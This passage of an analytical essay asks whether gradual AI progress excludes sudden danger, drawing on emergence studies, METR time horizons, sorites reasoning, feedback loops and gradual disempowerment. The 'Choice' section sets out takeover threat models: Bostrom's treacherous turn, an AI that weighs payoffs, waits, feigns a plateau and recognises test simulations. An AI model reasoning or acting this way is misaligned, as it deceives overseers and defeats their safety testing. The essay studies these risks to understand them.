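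Chance also affects the results, because training starts from random parameter values and researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random starts, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had largely learned the method and one that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, so the average score rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped from low to high. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score.

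They saw the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5. They replaced its last layers with random values 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with some MMLU questions. With 10 percent MMLU questions in the mix, the versions with half a billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around that level or better. Much of this jump came from learning to give an answer in the required format, which is less impressive than learning law or medicine.

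Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training each size ten times and saving copies throughout training. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once. Every run at the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some runs at smaller sizes never did. The point at which a model learned the task varied randomly between runs, but larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

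That jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when it predicts the next one. When the researchers put the new patterns from a copy saved after the jump into the copy saved just before it, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could. This is good evidence that something in the model had changed abruptly, regardless of how its performance was scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures of what happens inside a model. But these models are tiny by current standards. Even GPT-3 was more than 400 times as large as the largest Pythia model in the experiment.

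As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci conclude that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. They would be most convinced by an internal mechanism that explains the ability, and note that researchers haven't looked for one in most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric or prompts change, and whether some internal measure began to change before the score did.

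Overall progress can be smooth even when individual skills appear in jumps. If a model learns ten thousand small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, its average performance will rise smoothly. Gradualists can cite that average as evidence that intelligence rises without a break, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular skill will arrive gradually. Even when the probability of learning a skill changes smoothly with model size, this is little help to a developer who trains only one model of the largest size, because that model will either have the skill or not.

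### The length of tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tracks progress with a measure similar to the last column of the table. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about three and a half minutes.

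These figures follow an exponential trend, but the estimated pace depends on the starting date. In METR's January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The first rate amounts to less than fourfold growth a year, and the last to about seventeenfold. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, or roughly sevenfold growth a year, for the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

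A change in the rate of progress can matter more than a jump. AI Impacts had trouble finding a clear jump in book production after the invention of the printing press, but the time it took for production to double fell from 104 years to 43.

The trend also shows that ten years of progress is too large a threshold for identifying jumps in AI. If the horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. AI Impacts would not count a model that arrived one year early as a jump, but one year of progress at that rate would take a model from 12-hour tasks to 96-hour tasks, which is more than two working weeks.

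The table suggests how a steady trend in task length can produce sudden success on a given task. Each time the error rate per step halves, the length of task that a system completes 50 percent of the time roughly doubles. If developers halve the error rate every four months, starting from 20 percent, success on the 20-step task rises from 1 percent to 12, 36 and then 60 percent within a year, with no departure from the trend. Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, and METR measures them in hours of human work, but the same logic should roughly hold.

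METR's measure has now reached the limit of its tests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks of about that length and longer, including many that the model fails. Without them, the estimate depends mostly on how METR extends the curve past the data. METR said its June figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust. So nobody can tell from this measure whether progress in the rest of 2026 continued at the same pace, slowed down or jumped.

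### From almost nothing to 63 percent

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looked very different in the same year. The test consists of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every developer (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

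The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about its usual rate over this period. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope in Epoch AI's formula as the first ARC-AGI, half a year of ordinary progress would have raised a score of 0.5 percent to only about 2 percent. ARC-AGI-3 may be a steeper test. A game takes many moves, and a model that can't work out the goal gets almost nothing, so the arithmetic of the 20 steps probably explains part of the rise. Developers may also have worked on the skills the test requires once they knew what it was. A forecast of this score based on the general index would have been far too low.

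It is hard to say whether this was a jump by AI Impacts' method, which compares a new result with an earlier trend, because ARC-AGI-3 had none. AI Impacts excludes the first step of any new measure because going from zero to something would always count as an infinite number of years of progress.

On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, it scored 99.9 percent on another of the foundation's harnesses, which lets a model use its developer's own features for managing its memory. This shows that changing the software around a model can turn frequent failure into almost complete success without further training. Because the model and the date were the same, the 37-point difference doesn't measure how fast AI is improving.

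### Which measure bears on danger

Whether a model could do serious harm depends on how often it could complete a harmful plan, given its access and the defences in place. Its average score across many tests is a poor guide to this. Breaking into a well-defended network, for instance, usually takes a series of steps, and an intruder who completes most but not all of them may achieve nothing. The rate of complete success can therefore rise steeply while the underlying skills improve steadily.

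How much reliability an attacker needs depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If attempts take little effort and failures go unnoticed, even a 1 percent success rate is dangerous, because a hundred independent attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the system down, a plan that works 1 percent of the time is rarely worth trying, and the danger increases most as success on a single attempt becomes likely.

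A steep rise in complete success is also easier to predict than it looks if someone measures the right parts. Grace points out that people who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that came with the first intercontinental missiles, because a missile has to travel very fast to coast across an ocean. For AI, the equivalent is to record how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. A system that gets 18 steps of a 20-step attack right on average may complete the whole attack in only 12 percent of attempts, but halving its error rate per step would triple its success rate.

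## How can small changes lead to a different kind of outcome?

The gradualist argument is that because no point on the way is special, nothing very different lies at the end. Philosophers have known this form of reasoning since the fourth century BC, and most who study it think it contains a mistake. Here, nobody can say which step up from the thermostat would be the dangerous one, so a gradualist may conclude that none of them is.

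### Heaps of wheat

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain can't turn something that isn't a heap into one, so two grains don't make a heap either, and neither do three. By the same steps, a million grains don't make a heap, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) gives three conditions for an argument of this type. The argument needs a series ordered by whatever decides whether the description applies, in this case the number of grains. Neighbours in the series must differ only slightly. The description, "not a heap", must be true at the start of the series and false at the end.

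The gradualist's ladder can produce the same kind of argument. A thermostat can't take control of the world from people, and if one system can't, then a very slightly more capable one can't either. It would follow that no system can, however capable. But the reasoning also works in reverse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with heaps. If some system could take control, then a very slightly less capable one could too, and so on down to the thermostat. Since the same reasoning leads to opposite conclusions, it can't support either.

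A gradualist might object that AI doesn't meet the third condition, because no system could ever take control. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the most capable systems could do, and the small size of each advance is not evidence for it.

Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Epistemicists think every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't discover. On their view, a heap begins at an exact number of grains, so one step is false. Most others think there is no fact about whether the word applies in the unclear middle of the series, so at least one step is not fully true, but they agree with epistemicists that a million grains make a heap.

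LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* describes the line-drawing fallacy, which is to conclude that two things don't really differ because nobody can draw a definite line between them. No exact moment separates day from night, but 2 p.m. is certainly day and 2 a.m. is certainly night. Some lines would also be wrong, such as one that counted 1 p.m. as night. Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of the Heap* adds that a large enough difference in degree can amount to a difference in kind. According to the theory of evolution, for example, the differences between species are differences of degree.

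Pointing out the fallacy removes a reason to feel safe without giving evidence that AI is dangerous, since many gradual changes never produce anything important. Anyone who argues that AI is different has to describe how a gradual rise in capability would lead to a catastrophe.

### Continuous, slow and harmless

A continuous change can be fast or harmful, although people often assume that it is slow and harmless. The growth of a savings account is continuous, slow and harmless. An avalanche is continuous, because the snow passes through every point on its way down, but it is fast and dangerous. Lead can build up in a child's body continuously and slowly and still damage the brain.

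In *Continuity Assumptions*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit distinguishes a true break from a steep slope. In a true break, a quantity jumps from one value to another without taking any value in between. A steep slope can look the same from a distance, but it passes through the values in between. If AI progress is a steep slope, there would be systems that are fairly general but not fully so, or that try to deceive people and are bad at it. Developers could study those systems, and might slow down or stop when they saw the slope getting steeper. Kulveit thinks this makes some disaster scenarios less likely, but says that continuity does not imply safety.

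A commenter under the post tests the distinction with an extreme case in which an AI system goes from a preschooler's ability to superintelligence in 24 hours, passing through every level on the way. The commenter doesn't claim this is realistic, but thinks the stages in between would be of no practical use. Kulveit answers that developers could still set up fast automatic checks and halt the training at around human level. Another commenter puts the dividing line at the point where the change becomes too fast for people to observe and react to. That seems right, and it means the line depends on how quickly people can react as well as on the shape of the curve.

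*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with Mount Everest. Any two points on its face a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but nobody would want to ski down it. The post discusses a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose model contains no sudden jump in AI progress. He still expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman.

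The vocabulary of the debate makes this harder to see. Christiano's "slow takeoff" could last only a few years. Under Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's, that would be a moderate takeoff, which takes months or years. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that smooth progress could bring powerful AI sooner. One reason to expect this is that useful early systems attract money and help to build later ones.

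Steady growth in one quantity can also cause what looks like a sudden change in another. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI grows faster than everything else but is too small to affect total growth much until late. If AI starts at 0.1 percent of an economy and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3 percent a year, the whole economy grows by 3.1 percent in the first year, 4.4 percent in the fifth and 30 percent in the tenth. Someone watching only the total would think that something had changed in AI around the ninth or tenth year, even though AI had doubled every year.

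### Feedback

Suppose that each event of some kind causes, on average, k further events of the same kind. One event leads to k more, those lead to k × k more, and so on. If T is the total, counting the first event, then T equals 1 plus k times T, because each event caused by the first one starts a chain like the original. Solving for T gives

total number of events = 1 / (1 − k)

This formula also described a group passing on a share of its techniques to the next generation. It works only when k is below 1.

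| k | Total events from one starting event |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an event to the total, but raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 multiplies the total by 11. Going from slightly below 1 to slightly above 1 makes an even larger difference. After 1,000 rounds, a chain with a k of 0.99 has shrunk to about 0.004% of its starting size, while a chain with a k of 1.01 has grown about 21,000-fold.

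Adding a little uranium can make a nuclear reaction run away instead of dying out. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, adding uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it. The reaction runs away once k passes 1, even though the neutrons don't hit any harder and nothing new happens inside the atoms. Riots can spread in a similar way when each person who joins encourages others.

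The formula leaves out whatever the chain uses up, such as uranium or people who can still be infected. In an epidemic where each case at first infects two other people, k falls to 1 once half the population is immune, and the outbreak then shrinks. So "no limit" means only that the formula doesn't give the limit, which depends on the remaining supply.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help with AI research, and better systems presumably help more. This feedback doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Machines might become better at finding improvements, but progress will slow down if the difficulty of finding more grows even faster. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

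The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as less computing is needed to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, the computing time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency gains affect later research in two ways. They use up the easier discoveries or open the way to new ones, and they make AI systems more capable, so those systems contribute more to research.

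Suppose efficiency rises by 1 percent while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If the pace of further improvements then rises by more than 1 percent, the percentage growth rate increases with each improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If the pace rises by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential. If it rises by less, efficiency keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

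Three estimates decide which case applies.

- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year, so tripling the effort seems to triple the efficiency.
- Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- Each extra point on the index makes AI research more productive by some percentage, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

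For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to roughly triple research productivity again, which takes a compounded gain of about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, so seven points do not quite double productivity. They conclude that AI research is probably not accelerating itself in this sense today, but that the loop has been getting stronger and could soon sustain itself.

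Falling short of the mark is less reassuring than having a k below 1. A chain of events with a k of 0.6 stops after an average of 2.5 events, but in this model, research below the mark can continue indefinitely. Falling short also doesn't mean progress will be slow in practice, because the model describes what would happen if people stopped adding researchers and chips, and they have been adding both quickly.

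The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues took a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency from one study, but list a later estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the required gain from 15 percent per point to about 7, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less and the required gain is higher. The 9 percent is based on developers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of roughly 4. With inputs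 this uncertain, the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for determining whether the actual gain is large enough.

A loop that passes the mark may later fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two stages that each take 50 days, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that stage ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55. Making it a thousand times faster still leaves just over 50 days, so the whole process can never become quite twice as fast. Some improvements also have a low limit. A program that already makes 50 percent of the best possible use of its chips can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect effects like these to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to help with whatever is slowing progress down.

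AI research could also speed up without AI becoming equally good at everything else. It is easy to check whether an algorithm has become faster, so AI systems may improve quickly at speeding up algorithms while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to judge. Rapid progress on easily checked tasks would probably extend to mathematics and programming, but might affect the wider economy much less. AI companies can also spend their growing revenue on chips and data, which gives research a second, probably slower, feedback loop.

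### Contests

A small advantage can decide who gets everything. Suppose two players start with equal piles of chips and bet one chip per round until one runs out. The table shows the first player's chance of winning all the chips.

| Chance of winning each round | 10 chips each | 100 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 40% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 60% | 98% |

If two players start with 100 chips each, and one player's chance of winning each round rises from 49 to 51 percent, that player goes from almost certain to lose the game to almost certain to win it. Measuring only the player's skill would show hardly any change. A small edge matters more in a longer contest, because luck evens out over many rounds while the edge adds up.

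If people and misaligned AI systems competed for control of resources in this way, a small lead would be enough for AI to win, given time. But in the game, the loser gets nothing, nobody can leave, and neither side can change the rules or find allies. These conditions often don't hold in real life. In trade, both sides usually gain, and a company with a slightly worse product usually keeps some of its customers. People could also have AI systems on their side.

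The discussion under *Continuity Assumptions* bears on that last possibility. Kulveit wrote there in 2022 that no single AI system could yet kill everyone, and that people may want to keep it that way as AI improves. The power of any one system relative to everyone else would then matter more than how capable AI had become overall. A commenter replies that this is a good aim but may not be realistic. Before a hostile AI system could strike, people with AI help would need to have defences ready against seven kinds of attack, including engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid and tricks that start a nuclear war. If they had a 95 percent chance of being ready for each, and these chances were independent, their chance of being ready for all seven would be only 70 percent. Some defences may also be harder to build than the attacks they are meant to stop. And a military might refuse to let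 even a friendly AI system examine its nuclear computers, while a hostile one would do so without permission.

This is a reason to doubt that rough equality would be enough, but it doesn't show that people would lose. The commenter accepts that people might survive a single gap in the defences.

### Choice

A smooth change in circumstances can cause an abrupt change in behaviour when someone is choosing between two options. Suppose an AI system values the result of cooperating with people at 1, successfully seizing power at 5, and failing to seize it at 0. The average value of an attempt is then 5 times its chance of success. At a 19 percent chance, an attempt is worth 0.95, so the system cooperates. At 21 percent, it is worth 1.05, so the system tries to seize power. Its behaviour switches at 20 percent, although its goals are the same and its abilities have barely changed.

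In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a possibility he called the treacherous turn. An AI system with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because bad behaviour would lead people to shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to achieve its goals despite human opposition, it stops cooperating without warning. Until then, it behaves as a system with good goals would, so a long record of safe operation would be weak evidence about what a much more powerful system would do.

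The 20 percent threshold depends entirely on the payoffs. If success were worth 100 instead of 5, the system would switch at 1 percent. If cooperation were worth 2, it would switch at 40 percent. If a failed attempt had a payoff of -4 instead of 0, it would switch at about 56 percent. People may be able to change some of these payoffs, for instance by making cooperation more rewarding or failed attempts worse for the system.

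A system that expects its chance of success to improve has a reason to wait even after that chance passes 20 percent. If its chance is 25 percent this year and will be 60 percent next year, an attempt is worth 1.25 now and 3 next year. It might act early only if it expected people to replace it before then. Waiting would make the final attempt more dangerous and the period of good behaviour longer.

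The example assumes that the system has stable goals that a takeover would serve, weighs its chances, and has no objection to seizing power as such. A system that didn't want power, or that wanted to be honest with its developers, would not switch, whatever its chances of success. Finding out whether AI systems have such goals takes evidence from experiments and incidents, including those in which models have misbehaved, rather than arithmetic.

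If AI systems improve gradually, there is some hope of catching deception early, because some systems should try to deceive people before they are good at it. A system that estimates its chance of success at 25 percent when it is really 5 percent will usually fail, and people will find out. Kulveit suggests testing models throughout training for deception and signs of a treacherous turn, arguing that a model wouldn't go from being very bad at deception to being able to cause a catastrophe in one training step.

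One commenter doubts that developers would recognise the moment, because a misaligned system might pretend to have stopped improving at around human level. Even animals can pretend to be injured or dead when it helps them. But pretending well takes skill, so the first systems to try it should often do it badly. They would be easiest to catch if they overrated their abilities. A system that knew it was a poor liar might just behave well, and then tests would not detect its misalignment.

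Even if a system's willingness to do harm never changed, a small gain in ability could give it an option its predecessor lacked. A commenter on the same post points out that today's slightly better model might be able to kill everyone when yesterday's could not. Tests on yesterday's model could not have shown what it would do with that option. Developers can't safely give today's model a real chance to use that option, so they have to rely on simulations, which the model might recognise.

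### Accumulation without a threshold

Small changes can also lead to a very different outcome without any tipping point. Suppose that every month an organisation gives AI systems 1 percent of the decisions its staff still make. After a year, people make 89 percent of the decisions, after ten years 30 percent, and after twenty years 9 percent. No month stands out, and the amount handed over shrinks each time, but AI systems end up running an organisation that people used to run.

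Each transfer can be reasonable on its own. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make to their weight. The dieter is right each time that one chocolate makes almost no difference, but still fails to lose weight. Similarly, a manager may correctly judge that handing over one more task saves money and gives up hardly any control.

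The accumulation reply set out at the beginning relied on a threshold in the power of misaligned AI systems. This version doesn't need a threshold, and it may not need misalignment either. Kulveit writes that it is easy to imagine developers aligning individual human-level systems almost perfectly and people still ending up powerless, with no idea what is going on in the world. Every system might do what its user asked, while competition between users led to a world where humans no longer made most decisions.

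One weakness of this mechanism is that people can reverse a slow transfer. In the fifth year, the organisation's staff could take back the decisions they had given up. But by the twentieth year, many of the people who knew how to make those decisions would have left, and competitors that had kept their AI systems might have far lower costs. Reversal would get gradually harder, and there might be no precise date after which it became impossible, just as no precise number of grains turns a pile into a heap.

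A vague boundary also makes it hard to agree on where to stop. Fallacy Files recommends drawing an arbitrary line when a decision falls in a grey area, and sticking to it even if others object that it is arbitrary. For example, nothing special happens at 50 kilometres an hour, but a town that waited for a natural boundary would never set a speed limit.

### What the gradualist can answer

The best answer to the threshold argument is that AI might have a threshold, but nobody has shown that it does. Physicists can measure how close a pile of uranium is to a self-sustaining chain reaction, but nobody can measure how close an AI system is to being able to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* treats that ignorance as a reason to act early. A gradualist can reply that almost any growing technology might have an undiscovered threshold, and that we can't halt them all for that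 reason.

Many smooth rises also level off. Cunningham and colleagues report that in established industries, from farming to semiconductors, discoveries get harder to find as knowledge grows, so steady progress requires ever more research. AI could meet similar limits in chips, electricity, data or money. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that people notice exponential growth too late. In their example, bacteria that double every hour in a dish are invisible for a day or two and then cover the dish within hours, though their growth also stops when the dish is full.

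Limits on AI progress prevent catastrophe only if progress levels off below the danger point, and an S-shaped curve can level off either below or above it. The limits come from constraints such as the supply of chips and electricity. These might take effect just before AI becomes dangerous, but there is no obvious reason to expect that. The existence of limits is therefore a good argument against endless growth, but only a weak argument against catastrophe.

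The gradualist can also fairly ask for separate evidence for each mechanism. To show that feedback is strong, researchers have to measure how much AI speeds up research. The argument from contests requires evidence that a small lead sometimes wins everything, and the argument from choice requires evidence that some AI systems would want to seize power. The argument from accumulation requires evidence that people would keep handing over control and could not later get it back. Fission is good evidence that feedback can create a threshold, but it isn't evidence of what an AI system would choose to do.

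How worried we should be depends partly on how the mechanisms combine. In some scenarios they form a chain: feedback makes AI far more capable, which raises its chance of a successful takeover, and it then decides to attempt one. Every step has to happen, so each added step makes the scenario less likely. But accumulation, the slow transfer of decisions to AI, could lead to a loss of control even if AI research never sustained itself and no AI system ever tried to seize power. A gradualist who shows that one step in the chain won't happen has answered the takeover scenario, but still needs a separate argument about accumulation.

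## What does social change tell us?

Whole societies have changed in a similar way to the imaginary organisation that hands 1 percent of its decisions to AI every month. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that most people should live in cities. These shifts came from small changes, each with its own local reasons. Some of the changes added up slowly over generations, while others came quickly after years in which little seemed to happen. The two patterns support the accumulation reply in different ways.

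### Change that adds up

Suppose each generation keeps 95 percent of the norms it inherits and replaces the rest. People then share about 90 percent of their grandparents' norms, which hardly looks like a break. After twenty generations, or roughly 500 years, only 36 percent of the original norms remain (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), even though no generation changed more than any other. Writers on AI call gradual change in values "value drift", whether it happens in machines or societies.

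This calculation gives every norm the same weight, so it can't show whether the change matters. A society that replaced its table manners would get the same score as one that dropped an equal number of rules against cruelty.

The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century, is the best-known economic case. British output grew by less than 3 percent in most years. At 2 percent a year, an economy takes 35 years to double, and one bad harvest can hide a year's growth, but after two centuries the economy is more than 50 times as large. In 1750 most people in England lived in the countryside, and by 1851 about half lived in towns. The Industrial Revolution produced a different kind of society, even though it was several times slower than Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be.

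Optimists about AI cite the same history. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they argue that earlier waves of automation displaced some workers but also created new jobs and industries and raised productivity, so AI is unlikely to cause widespread unemployment. That argument depends on people still having something to sell that machines can't provide more cheaply. But the same survey reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances.

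### Change that tips

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. His main example was riots. In his model, a person's threshold is the share of the group that must already be rioting before that person joins in.

Imagine 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, and those two bring in the third. Each new rioter brings in exactly one more until all 100 have joined.

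If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens surrounding a deranged troublemaker.

Real thresholds would never line up as neatly as they do in this example, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the spread. As the spread increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

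The riot grows as long as more people are willing to join at its current size than are already rioting. Just below the critical spread, it stops while still small because nobody else is willing to join, whereas just above it, people keep joining until almost everybody has. The two crowds are nearly the same, and Granovetter found no obvious sociological reason for such a large difference.

Real people don't follow exact rules, though. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of joining that rises as the crowd approaches that person's threshold. At one of the noise levels they used, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45 percent chance of joining at that moment. A single missing person is then much less likely to stop the riot, and the outcome is far easier to predict. So Granovetter's swap of one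 person for another probably exaggerates how much the behavior of a real crowd depends on any one member.

Groups can still tip. Macy and Evtushenko also looked at groups with too few people willing to start anything, and found that a very small amount of randomness could set off the whole group. They suggest this may help explain the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise those who live through them. He argued that people under a repressive government hide what they really think, which he called preference falsification. Someone might hate the regime but protest only if a fifth of the city is already protesting. The regime therefore looks more popular than it is. As discontent grows, these thresholds fall without any outward sign, until some incident brings out enough protesters to bring out everyone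 else. Afterwards, many who had kept quiet claim that they always opposed the regime, which makes the revolution look inevitable.

These models are easier to apply after an event than before it. Nobody can measure a crowd's thresholds in advance, and a researcher who chooses them afterwards can account for almost any outcome. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) criticised the use of such models to explain the Arab Spring. Granovetter pointed out that his own model doesn't explain where people's preferences come from.

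Granovetter meant his model to cover any choice between two options that depends on what others do, including whether to adopt a new technology. A company's decision to let AI run a department could be such a choice. Suppose many managers would rather keep people in charge but would hand control to AI once 30 percent of their competitors had. The industry might stay mostly human for years and then switch within months, even though the AI systems had hardly improved. A survey of what managers wanted would not have predicted the switch. It is an open question whether companies have such thresholds, but a steady rise in AI capability would not rule out a sudden change in how much power people give it.

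### Descendants who disagree with us

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, uses social change to argue against singling out AI as something to fear. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he argues that our descendants would have ended up with different values even if nobody had invented AI. He assumes that human culture is very flexible, that cultures have changed at about the same rate as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this rate will probably increase more than 50-fold in the next century or so.

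If he is right about the rate, the drift that took twenty generations in the earlier calculation would take about ten years. People would live alongside more powerful successors who shared barely a third of their norms.

Hanson compares this with the fear that a single AI system will rapidly improve itself and kill everyone. The successors in that story are machines instead of people, and he asks whether that difference can matter so much. The change is also faster, which he finds implausible. He grants that a single all-conquering AI system would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it had overtaken. But even with human successors, he says, it is far from certain that older people could live off their investments if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

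In a second essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson attributes the special fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AI systems will be like.

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's argument and clarifies the factual dispute. People who fear AIs more than they fear future humans think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and also more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims. He complained that the people he asked just assumed future humans would share more of our values, and couldn't say much about why.

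One possible explanation is biology. Cultures differ widely, but people everywhere inherit much the same needs and feelings. Most parents love their children, and most people are afraid of dying. If some norms rest on that inheritance, drift will slow as fewer of the original norms that can change remain. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 60 percent of norms are fixed in this way and that each generation replaces an eighth of the others.

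| Generations | Original norms left if any norm can change | Original norms left if 60 percent are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 60% | 71% |
| 20 | 36% | 63% |
| 40 | 13% | 60% |

Both societies lose 5 percent of their norms in the first generation, so someone who watched for only one generation couldn't tell them apart. The fact that human values drift therefore doesn't show that the drift has no limit.

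AI systems have no such inheritance. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may give them many human values, but a system can describe a value accurately without acting on it. *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* objects that Hanson's argument relies on AI systems starting out somewhat human-like and keeping many of our traits as they become stranger, and that present training methods are far from producing anything like a digital human.

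Biology limits social change less than it may seem to, since people with the same needs and feelings as ours have practised slavery and human sacrifice. Hanson could fairly say that shared biology would not protect an older generation from a more powerful younger one. But it does make it unlikely that social change would leave no people at all, because a human society would have to want its own members dead. A commenter on Hanson's post objects that he hardly mentions this difference, although it seems rather important. Even if our descendants were strange and hostile, they would still be people and could change their minds again.

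### When institutions stop needing people

Another reason human drift has had limits is that every institution so far has depended on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base their account of AI risk on the possibility that institutions will stop needing people. They call a social system aligned if it broadly gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of the alignment comes from the system's dependence on human work and thought. People easily overlook this dependence because they have never seen a society without it.

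| System | What it has needed from people | How AI could end the need | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and the spending that wages pay for | AI does nearly all mental work more cheaply | Companies produce less of what people want |
| Culture | People to create, spread and adopt ideas | AI systems write, choose and respond to most content | Harmful ideas can survive without human supporters |
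| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and willing compliance | AI-run companies pay the taxes, and AI does the policing and administration | Governments have less reason to protect citizens' rights |

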